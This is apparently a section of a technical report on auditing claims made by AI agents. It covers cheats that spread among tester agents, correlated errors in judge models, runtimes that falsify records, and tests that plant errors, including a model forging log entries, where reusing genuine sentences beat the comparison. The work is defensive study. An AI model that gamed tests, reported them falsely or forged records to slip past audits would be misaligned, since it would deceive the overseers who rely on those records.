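Suppose five testers share a record and one writes code that returns the expected answer for a failing test. If the others copy the trick, the release agent receives five attested passes with valid receipts, all based on one cheat. The "passed" result in a claim record closely resembles Vaid's "accepted" label, so showing it to other senders could spread the cheating. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might help too, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

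How far cheating would spread in a real company is uncertain, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

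### Why honest agreement is weak evidence

Judges can also be wrong together without copying each other. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two judges accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept:

both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

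If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept about 3.3%. If they make exactly the same errors, both accept 10%, and the second judge catches no false claims that the first missed. Among 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

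Taking the second judge from a different model family helped surprisingly little. With classifiers that read the models' internal states, mixing families cut the correlation between the judges from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. A designer should therefore choose the second judge mainly for its accuracy.

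The runtime can test judges without known answers by asking each one about c2 and, separately, about its opposite. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The test misses a judge that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may still make the same mistakes.

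Different evidence helps more than additional agents. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language model produce many reports from the same document and combined them as if they were independent. As the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, the share of the resulting ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. Using more independent documents removed the problem. The release agent should check c2 by querying the gateway's traffic log instead of asking a second agent to repeat the text search.

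### When the recorder is corrupted

If the runtime writes false records, the fields it attests are worthless. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's runtime falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and adding a sentence the model never wrote in the other half. The runtime protected the record with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because it shows only that nobody has changed the record since the runtime wrote it.

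Reading a record closely was not enough to detect careful alterations. In a separate test, the model reader with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of altered records. It worked much better to compare the runtime's record with a second one, in which outside software logged the runtime's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Comparing the two records in both directions exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a further 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms.

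It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, so records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them.

A corrupted runtime could also report to the model that a failed test had passed. The log of model traffic would then contain the same false report. When Dai and colleagues tried this, the log of processes still held the test program's exit code, which exposed the false report in all 11 cases. However, for the last tool output of a run, the outside record has the exit code but not the text.

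The operator of the second record could falsify it as well. Dai and colleagues guarded against this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime, so a company would have to add one. Ghosh advises receivers to stop trusting a signing key once the company discovers it was stolen, and to treat everything they have accepted since the theft as unverified.

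### Same records, same verdict

A check can use only the message and the records. Suppose two situations produce the same message and records, but the claim is true in the first and false in the second. The check must give the same verdict in both. "Passed" would be wrong in the second situation and "failed" would be wrong in the first, so only "undetermined" is never wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this as a lemma. A check can therefore guarantee only things that affect the message or the records.

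Randomizing the verdict doesn't help. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) considers a rule that accepts with probability a, refuses with probability b and stays undecided with probability r, with the same probabilities in both situations. Since a + b = 1 − r, at least one of a and b is (1 − r)/2 or more. Accepting is wrong in one situation and refusing is wrong in the other, so the rule errs with probability at least (1 − r)/2 in one of them. For example, a rule that stays undecided 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two situations.

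Zhao also shows that the rule for searches applies to records in general: one match refutes a claim, but only full coverage supports it. To support c2, the company needs a gateway that no call can bypass, so that its records would have shown any call.

The argument rules out guarantees, but the check may still be useful. If false claims that leave the same records as true ones are rare, accepting the claim may be a reasonable risk, and past releases can show roughly how rare they are. Behera and Payal constructed their matched pairs of situations, so their results don't show how often such pairs occur in practice. Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk from a hostile sender, though, because the sender will look for situations in which a false claim leaves the same records as a true one.

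### Four hard cases

The developer blog's statement that partners will move to version 2 in September could be wrong. A program that looks for the quotation in the blog will find it even if the statement is wrong. An independent search may help, for example by finding a partner's requests to the old endpoint in the gateway log, but not if it finds only pages that copied the blog.

The tester could also leave out a search that found a caller, and PCM can't prevent this. Only a complete log that covers the whole team would reliably reveal the omission, because another agent may have run that search.

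An unlisted assumption can leave the records unchanged too. If nobody mentions that staging differs from production, rerunning the tests on staging gives the same pass. Releasing the change to one production server might expose the difference even if nobody has mentioned it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out another weakness of rerunning a check. The person who wrote the check may share a misunderstanding with whoever configured the agent, in which case every rerun repeats the error.

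Observing what happens after the release provides new evidence, but it can take a long time. A problem that affects one quarterly billing job could go unnoticed for months. Behera and Payal simulated software updates that might harm some group of users. In a harder test, they tried 18 combinations of harm size, affected group size and share of missing data. Only four allowed a reliable decision within 20,000 attempted observations.

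In the last case, a sender states a probability it doesn't believe. Suppose the tester believes c2 has a 60% chance of being true but writes 85%. The outcome of c2 alone can't show that the number was insincere. Over 100 independent claims stated at 85%, an honest and calibrated tester would usually have between 78 and 92 true claims, while a tester that exaggerated this much every time would have about 60. Scoring therefore exposes a habit of exaggeration, although it can't distinguish dishonesty from overconfidence. A single lie among 100 claims would hardly change the sender's score, even if it was about the one claim that mattered.

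### Testing with planted errors

To find out what its own checks catch, a company can plant errors and count the mistakes:

1. Write down the classes of error, the correct verdicts and the pass marks before the first run. Include errors from all five kinds of failure in the table at the start of this section.
2. Confirm that the checks accept a set of honest messages, then plant one error in a copy of each.
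3. Label every message according to what really happened, never according to a checker's verdict.
4. Count false acceptances and false refusals separately. Count "undetermined" separately too, and treat it as correct when the records can't settle the claim.
5. Give receivers the same information in plain text and compare the results.
6. Remove one field at a time and repeat the test.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested honest messages first, then ran 1,600 checks covering 16 kinds of error. The software accepted 100 of the altered cases, all of which lacked a receipt under settings that made receipts optional. This is a good reason to make fields required.

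False refusals need as much attention as false acceptances, because a checker that refuses everything never accepts a false claim. It also helps to test a baseline that checks only whether a record in the right format is present. In *DEMM-Bench* (2026), such a baseline judged the evidence sufficient in 56 of 64 cases and was wrong in 48 of them.

For the comparison in step 5, the plain text has to include everything in the record, such as the 38 repositories searched and the three left out. If the company instead compares the records with the tester's original one-line report, it can't tell whether the fields or the extra information helped.

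Before removing a field, the company has to update the schema, or the validator will reject every message. Removing a field may make no difference because another field catches the same error. For example, the log and the receipt may each expose an invented test run. The company should therefore also try removing both together before deciding that either is unnecessary. Zhao suggests deleting the independent record as well, and shortening a log and re-signing it to see whether the checks detect the change.

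The company should run the same messages through both versions of the test and count the verdicts that change. Suppose that removing the assumptions field turns 12 correct verdicts into errors and two errors into correct verdicts. If the field made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the checks catch all of 300 planted errors. If the true rate of false acceptance is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

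p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A perfect score in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1%. For other large numbers of trials, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

The limit applies to the whole mixture of errors. If the 300 trials contain 60 errors of each of five kinds, the failure rate for any one kind could still be nearly 5%. Rewording an error also doesn't create an independent trial. If the company writes ten errors and rewords each one 30 times, it may learn little more than it would from ten trials. With no failures in ten trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

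These rates describe the errors that the company planted, but an attacker can look for an error that the checks miss. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules of their comparison and had it make 100 attempts to add a false entry to a record. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, and all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. The overall success rate was therefore 35%, but an attacker who knew about this gap could have succeeded every time. A one-line change to the comparison closed the gap, and the model then failed in all 50 attempts of a second round. The planted errors should therefore include some from a person or model that knows the rules and is trying to beat them, and the company should repeat the test after every fix.
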